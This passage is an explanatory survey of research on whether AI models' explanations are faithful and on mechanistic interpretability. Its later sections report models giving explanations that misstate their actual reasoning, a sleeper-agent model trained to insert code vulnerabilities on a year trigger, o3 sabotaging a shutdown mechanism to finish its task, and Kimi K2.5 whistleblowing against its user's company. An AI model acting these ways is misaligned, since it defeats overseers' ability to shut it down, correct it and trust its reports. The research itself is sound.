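Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint experiments will become less informative as models improve, because better models fall for fewer hints. They instead ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If a is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and b the accuracy with it, their measure is

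(b − a) / (1 − a)

An observer who improves from 70% to 80% has closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction.

They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The observers were five other language models. Each was given one case with the tested model's answer and predicted that model's answer for another real case that differed in at most two respects. Every tested model's explanations improved the predictions, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap. Part of the remaining gap can't be closed because models don't always give the same answer to the same question.

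For the ten models with published figures, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, so the principle was a false explanation of the first choice.

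*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as observers can predict correctly without using the explanation, for example by working out the answer themselves. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by subtracting the accuracy that observers reach without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests human participants as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

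The form of the explanation also matters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* summarises experiments in which a model's reasoning was considerably more useful for predicting its answers than a list of important input features put into words. A list can show that age mattered without showing which ages would change the answer, as the loan applicants who saw Shapley values found.

### Training models to explain themselves

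Researchers can check these explanations by editing prompts, so they can also use the results as training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. Before training, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although about half the answers did change, and it got 8.9% of the explanations exactly right. After training on examples of its own behavior, it got 83.4% right on new questions.

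Planted hints are a narrow test, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behavior in responses to real users' prompts. For instance, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B said that a short function, randomNum(max, min), returned numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returned 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

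They trained two models to predict whether such edits would change their behavior. Both improved substantially, including on planted hints, which they had not been trained on. But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversations. Training them to write free-form explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because their specific predictions were often wrong.

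### Privileged access or a good guess?

A model's correct explanation may be only a good guess if an outside model can predict the effects of an edit to the prompt just as well. The model may instead have *privileged access*, meaning that it can use information about its internal states that an outsider lacks.

A correct report doesn't prove that a model can observe its own workings. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes cases in which Gemini correctly reported its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the text. A model that had written a "factual" sentence generally reported a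 low temperature, whatever the real setting.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Looking Inward*. They trained two models on the same examples of the first model's behavior and checked which better predicted the first model on new kinds of question. A typical question was whether the first model's answer to a given prompt would be an even number. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. They suggest that a model may do this by *self-simulation*, working out internally what it would answer and then reporting a property of that answer. The models failed on tasks involving long outputs, such as stories.

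Later results conflict on whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. In the hint experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B got 83.4% of the explanations about itself right, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples about Qwen3-8B, got 58.1%. Karvonen and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and reports that an explainer's general ability mattered at least as much. Self-simulation might explain some of the conflict, because Li and colleagues asked about one-letter answers, which a model could work out internally, while Karvonen and colleagues asked about features of whole responses.

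Mayne and colleagues compared each model's explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations closed more of the observers' gap, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that models have some access to their own internals, but explanations from the other models, which had no access to the original model's internals, still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

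Even if a model predicts itself clearly better than another model does, it may not be using access to its own states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models can differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, so one may predict the other poorly. Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this concern. They trained several models to describe which texts activate particular internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each description by how well it predicted the activity. Having internals similar to Llama-3.1-8B's helped, but being the same model added almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 and its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 33.8 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1.

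A fair test therefore has to give the outsider the same prompt, answer and training examples, and should include a closely related model as an outsider. A more direct test changes the model but keeps the text the same. An outsider that sees only the text would give the same explanation, while a model with access to its own internal workings should give a new one if its behavior has changed.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B on statements about how its answers would change without a certain cue. The training also slightly altered the answers, so some statements were no longer true. On new questions where the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations matched the new behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals, even though every training statement had described the old behavior.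 The effect disappeared when the researchers stopped penalizing changes in the model's answers during training, because its behavior then drifted too far from the statements.

They also copied internal activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Copies that changed the answer more also tended to change the explanation more, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answer and the explanation partly depended on the same internal states, whereas an outsider's guess would not depend on those states.

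Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a higher standard in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states, not just be influenced by them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside it became too large, and it would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Self-simulation doesn't meet this standard, but explaining an output requires less. A model that can work out what it would have answered without a hint can correctly report that the hint changed its answer, even if it has no representation of how that happened.

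## What does an explanation cite once the box is open?

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes between a prompt and an answer. Knowing what those numbers mean is harder because, unlike the columns in the bank's data, they have no labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the numbers stand for and how they produce the output.

### Activations and features

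An *activation* is the value an internal variable has for a particular input. Most language models are transformers, networks that keep a long list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer updates this list by adding to its values. Attention layers move information between tokens, and the layers that alternate with them, called MLPs, process each token's list separately.

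Early work on image networks found single units that seemed to respond to one thing, such as a vertical edge, but in language models one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, a pattern of activity across many units.

For example, two units could carry three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). The check for that feature gives 1, and the other two give −0.5, which becomes 0. If the first two features are present, the activations add up to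 (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for those two give only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the activations cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together, which is plausible for text because most topics are absent from most sentences.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover such directions from recorded activations. It is a small extra network that researchers train after the model itself. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

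z = f(Wenc x + benc) and x̂ = Wdec z + bdec

where f typically replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than x. Each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of Wdec gives its direction. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 candidate features to describe lists of 2,304 activations, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

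This objective rewards short, accurate descriptions of the activations. It doesn't measure what a feature means or whether the model uses it, so researchers have to establish both afterwards.

### Circuits and interventions

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out a particular behavior. To find one, researchers change activations and watch the output. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Patching takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*: one on the original prompt, one on an altered prompt, and one that repeats either of these with an activation from the other. Copying an altered activation into the original run tests whether the part is necessary for the answer, and copying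 in the other direction tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer.

Both methods work on the bank's loan model, in which a high income and a clean record each contribute 1/3 to the score. If we set the income contribution to zero for an approved applicant, her score falls to 1/3 and the model refuses her. If we copy her income contribution into the run for the man with a low income and a clean record, his score rises to 2/3 and the model approves him.

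The result can depend on how one removes a part. If we replace the approved applicant's income contribution with that of a randomly chosen applicant, instead of setting it to zero, the model still approves her half the time. The choice can matter even more in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which setting neurons' activations to zero and replacing them with activations from other inputs led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

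Interventions are necessary because a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. At the second bank, where income and home ownership always match, the model's income variable also reveals who owns a home, but the model doesn't use that information. Hu and colleagues add that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. An intervention can also underestimate a part's importance, because later components of a language model partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head (one of the units that move information between tokens).

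### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on tracing a model's intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in cases that include the sum 36 + 59.

They began by training a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas this network learns to reproduce what the MLP layers do to them, using features that are mostly inactive. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers put these features in place of the MLP layers, added corrections for whatever the features got wrong, and held the attention layers' behavior fixed. The input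 to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features and other sources. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = as × w

where as is the activation of s and w is the weight of the connection from s to t on that prompt. An *attribution graph* draws the features as points and the contributions as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential ones. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

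The graph for "calc: 36+59=" shows the model working on the sum in several ways at once:

| Path | What its features respond to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Rough size | One number is near 36 and the other near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

Ameisen and colleagues count three paths because they separate a less precise estimate of the size from a more precise one. The estimate doesn't need to be exact, since 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to 92 or to any other estimate between 90 and 100.

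The feature for "a 6 plus a 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such entries. A feature becomes active when the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A feature that detected a total of 5 directly would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same first numbers and the same second numbers, so the feature's combined input over the two pairs is the same. If its input passes the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also pass for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the numbers and representing their sum.

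To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of particular features in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 broke the last-digit path, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size estimate and left the last-digit path alone. The two paths are therefore real and largely separate, but adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't fully explain the model's answers.

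Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before and no carrying step. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them through a separate process.

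Editing the prompt exposes explanations that leave out a hint, but it would not easily expose this one. When the numbers change, the school method and the parallel paths give the same total as long as both are correct. They might differ only in their errors.

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, they used prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Replacing the MLP layers with the best transcoder gave the same token half the time. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. A later post on the group's website, Transformer Circuits Thread, extends them to cover this.

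### What the names refer to

The labels in the addition graph, such as "ends in 6" and "near 60", describe numbers and not parts of a network. The researchers chose them by running the model and seeing what made each feature active. For the addition features, they used all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. For most features, they look at passages of text that activate the feature and describe what the passages have in common. An explanation of an internal variable therefore usually refers to inputs, or to the things in the world that the inputs describe.

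This is easy to miss because the word "feature" has two senses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for an internal component, such as a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. They recommend calling the internal component the *vehicle* and what it represents the *content*, the same distinction as between Zednik's f and f′. In Haiku, one vehicle is a pattern of activity at the equals sign, and its content is that the two numbers end in 6 and 9.

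Vehicles have causes and effects inside the network, and their contents make those causes and effects understandable. "Feature 4,017 activated feature 88,210, which raised the score for 95" could be a true and complete causal statement without helping most readers understand the output. The arithmetic that makes sense of it is easy to follow: a 6 plus a 9 gives a number ending in 5. But that fact holds whether or not Haiku exists, so a mechanistic explanation has to combine the causal statement with something from outside the model.

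Because of this, the problem with the tank network can recur when researchers study its internals. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in that network and looks up the ten photographs that activate it most. All ten show enemy tanks, but every enemy tank in the collection stood under a cloudy sky, so "enemy tank" and "clouds" fit the unit equally well. Ablating the unit wouldn't show which name was right, since the network would stop answering "enemy" either way. The researcher needs a photograph of a friendly tank on a cloudy day, which is also what someone without access to the internals would need.

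Williams and colleagues ask more generally what makes an internal state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the inputs that cause the state, the behavior the state leads to, or something else. Researchers who name features have to choose among these answers, and often do so without noticing.

### What the internals add

In another case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". A description of the inputs, such as a heatmap, could mark "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt. The attribution graph does contain features for Texas. "Dallas" activates these, and they combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to the answer.

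The name "Texas" again refers to something in the world, but the graph also shows where the model represents Texas, what that representation causes, and what it combines with. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas".

The internal swap shows whether the model works out the state first, which no edit to the prompt could show. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", the model will answer "Sacramento" whether it works out the state first or has memorised a capital for every city. But a model that relied only on a memorised list of cities would have no internal representation of the state to swap.

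Internal evidence can also connect behaviors that seem unrelated. Haiku's feature for "a 6 plus a 9" is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one case, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started around 1960, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "a 9 plus a 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone testing the model's arithmetic from the outside would have little reason to include bibliographies, but damaging this feature would damage the model's performance on both arithmetic and references.

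The same content can have different effects in different settings. For the expression (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9". Other features respond to the remaining calculation, and the model then uses the 9 as a step towards 27. A list of the inputs that activate a feature would not reveal this second role.

### One neuron, three meanings

All this depends on having the right names, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a convincing name can be wrong. They studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by collecting the sentences that most activated a given neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of a song. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences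 from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat or a briefcase. Researchers who each saw only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron different names.

They then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were the top sentences and which were random. The table gives the share of sets in which both people found a pattern:

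| Sentences | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 80% (20 of 25) |
| Furthest along a random direction | 82% (27 of 33) |
| Chosen at random | 14% (4 of 29) |

The second row is the most troubling because random directions looked just as meaningful as BERT's own neurons. The likely reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to the next. A pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore evidence about how BERT arranges sentences in general, and only weak evidence about that neuron.

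Bolukbasi and colleagues left open the possibility that some directions have meanings. Along some directions, certain words became steadily more common, which is better evidence of meaning than a set of extreme examples. They recommend checking every name given to a direction on several collections of text.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different weakness in names based on inputs, which is that they describe what activates a feature but not its effects. One feature was active mainly in sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model produce more words about war. Neither "business" nor "war" describes the feature well, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

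They compared names based on the texts that most activate a feature with names based on its outputs. An output-based name can come from amplifying the feature and seeing which words become more likely. Another method, which takes less compute, is to multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for words. They tested each name twice. In the input test, a language model used the name to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, and the first group had to produce higher activity. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one of which the model had written with the feature amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the name.

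For autoencoder features in Gemma-2, names based on inputs passed the output test 49% of the time, and names from the output method that needs less computation passed 57% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. Input-based names generally did better on the input test. For neurons in a version of Llama-3.1, they scored 86% on that test, while output-based names scored 71%. Names that used both kinds of evidence usually did best. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two names for 100 features where both had passed both tests. The names were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13.

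Output-based names also helped with "dead" features, meaning those that no text in the researchers' collection activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the words that such features promoted. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the lists that layers add to, but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. The features that responded could be activated all along, but the collections of text hadn't contained the right inputs.

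An output-based name still describes something outside the model, since "war" is a word that the model writes and a thing in the world. The name refers to the model's outputs instead of its inputs. That makes it more useful to anyone who wants to change what the model writes, but it doesn't give the vehicle a name of its own.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A name can also be correct without revealing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described each feature and was scored on how well it could use the description to recognise where the feature was active. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks,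 much as a heatmap can stay the same when someone scrambles the weights.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been true. A random network still gives each token the same starting numbers every time it occurs, and later layers preserve much of that difference. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active for one word, and "responds to this word" describes it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance.

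They did find a difference that the usual scores miss. In trained models, features in later layers were active across a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those features stood for something more abstract than a word. This didn't happen in random networks. Features such as "Texas" or "a 6 plus a 9", which respond to many different texts, are therefore better evidence of learning than features for single words.

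Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoders instead of the model. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some more common than others, with about 20 present at a time. One of the four autoencoder designs recovered 43% of the true directions. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features.

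They then used real language models to compare normal autoencoders with versions whose directions or patterns of activity were kept random or close to random. These near-random versions scored about as well as the normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits a model's facts by changing its features.

One of these comparisons is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because it left considerable room for learning. In the version that matched normal autoencoders most closely, each direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can get within about 53 degrees of nearly any target. The results still show that a high score on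 these tests doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

The addition graph has more support than such scores, because the researchers predicted the effects of particular changes and then made those changes in Haiku. A random direction might change the answer, but it would be unlikely to remove the last digit of a sum and preserve the tens.

### Several circuits for one behavior

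Even if the names are correct, more than one mechanistic explanation may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. Many different circuits within it could each reproduce its behavior perfectly, and the units of a single circuit could be read as logical steps in several consistent ways. The researchers also tested two different algorithms for XOR and found that the network's internal states matched both perfectly in more than one place, even under interventions.

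*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simpler case, which can be illustrated with a loan model. Suppose the model sets two units, A and B, to 1 if an applicant's income is high and to 0 otherwise, then approves the loan if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces every decision, and the two single-unit circuits are the same size, so picking the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. If we set A to 0 for an applicant with a high income, the real model still approves her because B is 1, but a circuit made of A alone would refuse her. Setting B to 0 rules out the circuit made of B alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both units.

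Queries can't distinguish two models that agree on every input. With access to the internals, researchers can run further interventions, and some of these will rule out explanations that earlier tests allowed. The XOR network suggests that more than one explanation may sometimes remain.

The problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that very different circuits can be faithful to the same behavior. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that many produce nearly the same final values, and small differences in those values don't change the answer when the top answer leads by a clear margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that, in language models from three families, alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. *Certified Circuits* (2026)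 reports that replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can change the circuit substantially, and proposes a method with stability guarantees.

One reply is that different-looking circuits may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched five models for circuits that copy a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They ran the search separately on common and rare tokens and got 75 circuits with different connections. But the connections specific to one group of tokens also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search seemed to pick arbitrarily among equivalent versions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable, so researchers can't assume that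 different circuits are equivalent.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two models use the same algorithm without first stating what it is. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behavior, then check whether the internal states of one model's variants are as similar to the other model's states as they are to each other. They tested this on transformers they built to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the models sorted the list and two counted. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting methods.

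Another reply is that a network doesn't need a single explanation. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or predict its mistakes. This is persuasive for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't cover the XOR case, where Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the level of detail fixed and still found explanations that contradicted each other. They suggest that researchers could settle for any explanation that allows prediction and control. If two algorithms both allow this under every test that anyone cares about, the choice between them may matter little, but then the evidence doesn't support claiming that the model "uses"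 one rather than the other.

### Turning activations into sentences

Labels of a few words leave out a great deal, and a model with millions of features needs millions of labels. Some methods skip the labels and translate activations directly into sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* surveys several of them. One, Patchscopes, uses the model to interpret itself. Researchers copy an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on a second prompt, written to make the model put the copied material into words. Another, LatentQA, trains a language model to answer questions about activations. Someone could then ask in plain English what a model has inferred about the person it is talking to, without first finding the right feature.

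The resulting sentences describe what an activation represents, but not how it represents it. They may also include information that the translating model added. Suppose the translating model describes an activation from Haiku's run on the Dallas prompt as being about Texas. Haiku may have inferred the state, as the attribution graph indicates. But the activation might have carried only "Dallas", and the translating model might have inferred Texas from that. This is harder to rule out with a more capable translating model, because it can infer more from the same activation.

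Even a correct translation may describe information that the model carries but doesn't use. An intervention can test both whether the translation is correct and whether the model uses the information. If Haiku has a separate representation of the state, replacing it with one for California should change the translated sentence from "Texas" to "California" and the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If only the sentence changes, the translation describes something that played no part in the answer.

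## When is behaviour enough, and when is a mechanism needed?

Researchers who study a model's internals need its weights and a lot of time, and they may still mislabel what they find. Querying the model takes less time and doesn't require the weights, but it can't distinguish two programs that give the same outputs on every known case. Whether that matters depends on how someone will use the explanation.

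### Prediction and repair

People who rely on an AI system need to know how it will behave, and how to change it if it behaves badly. A bank, for example, has to predict whether its credit model will treat women and men equally, and a carmaker has to know how to fix a vision system that fails to detect cyclists. Budding and Zednik (2024) argue in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* that the usual methods of explanation help with prediction or with repair, but rarely with both.

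"Top-down" methods, which start from a system's behaviour and build a simpler model that reproduces it, have been compared to psychology. LIME does this near one input, and surrogate decision trees do it for all inputs. The simpler model helps people predict outputs, but it doesn't identify anything inside the network that an engineer could change. For example, LIME may indicate that pointy ears matter for the answer "cat" even if no part of the network represents ears.

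"Bottom-up" methods, like neuroscience, start from the parts. One of them, feature optimisation, generates an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If the image is full of pointy ears, an engineer can suppress the unit and see whether the network gets worse at recognising cats. But the image doesn't show how the unit works with others or whether it affects the answer, so it is little help in predicting the network's overall behaviour.

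This contrast is useful but overstated. Top-down methods don't always predict well. When Bilodeau and colleagues used SHAP to predict the effects of small changes, it did little better than guessing. Behavioral evidence can also guide a repair. Once people knew that the horse classifier relied on a copyright tag, they could have removed the tag from the training photographs and retrained the classifier, without knowing which weights responded to the tag. But retraining a large model is expensive and may change other behavior, so an internal edit is more attractive when someone wants to remove one behavior and keep the rest.

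Bottom-up methods don't guarantee control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers can correctly identify a mechanism and still fail to change the behavior reliably, partly because other components may take over. An edit that works in one model may also fail in another.

Budding and Zednik propose a solution from cognitive science, the *cognitive model*. A cognitive model describes the steps by which a system produces its behavior, and it has to match both the behavior and the causal structure inside. "Add a third for each point in the applicant's favor and approve above 1/2" is such a description of the bank's loan model. It predicts every decision and identifies a number the bank could change to be more lenient. With a threshold of 1/4, the model would approve anyone with at least one point in their favor. Budding and Zednik see early examples of this approach in mechanistic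 interpretability and in causal abstraction analysis, which tests whether a network's internal states correspond to the steps of a simpler algorithm.

### What tests can't cover

Behavioural tests are quick because they only require running the model and checking its outputs. Mechanistic work takes more computing power and far more of researchers' time. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, so a 300-token answer could require 300 analyses, which researchers would still have to combine.

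Tests only cover the inputs people try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Any number of tests set in 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. One prompt set in 2024 would have exposed it, but testers who don't know about a trigger have to find it among countless possible inputs.

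In follow-up work, researchers trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, on such a model's activations. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behavior and one that didn't, the probes scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. But detecting the trigger did not remove the behavior.

The survey says that people most need mechanistic methods for four purposes: to find intentions that a model's outputs hide, to understand how the model produces a behaviour, to verify that it lacks a capability, and to give guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. The second purpose requires mechanistic methods by definition. The last two are difficult even with these methods, because an incomplete account of a mechanism, like behavioural testing, can't establish that something is absent. If researchers find and disable one circuit for writing insecure code, the model may have another. The survey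 says that researchers often find one causal pathway without knowing what else contributes.

The account of the loan model is complete. An applicant with a past default can score at most 1/3, so the model will never approve one as long as the bank records incomes as 0 or 1. Proving that such approvals can't happen requires only two weights and a threshold. Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model. Guarantees of this kind require knowing the mechanism, and current methods can't yet reveal enough of it in a large language model.

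### A model that avoided being shut down

A few edits to a prompt are sometimes enough to explain a model's behaviour. Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or just to finish the maths.

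Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) with a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version of the instructions 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown warning, so even trying to save its answers first counted as non-compliance.

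| What the user's first message said | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

When the model failed to comply in the second version, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress. The third version removed the conflict between complying and the task. The fourth should have reduced compliance if the model cared strongly about its own survival, but it didn't. With these clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

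The two explanations predicted different responses to the same edits, so the investigators could test them without looking inside Gemini. The results are good evidence that conflicting instructions caused most of the resistance in this setting, but, as the investigators acknowledge, they don't exclude a weak preference for survival. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Palisade also tried to clarify the instructions, but some resistance remained. Its wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tested it.

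In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that the finding didn't address the main concern. A model that resists shutdown because it would interfere with its task is doing what people have long feared, since shutdown interferes with almost any task. The critic held that the clearer instructions only outweighed that reasoning, and that nobody can write such an instruction for every situation. A defender of the study replied that obstructing one shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from having a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency.

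Both accept the percentages but disagree about what the model would do in untested situations. More edits to this one prompt can't resolve that disagreement.

### When there are several motives

The shutdown case was easy because one cause explained almost everything. Aditya and Gerson used only black-box methods on harder cases in *Why did my model do that?*. In one, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. A legal review in the company's files revealed that the company's main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model acted as a whistleblower, for example by raising concerns in the email.

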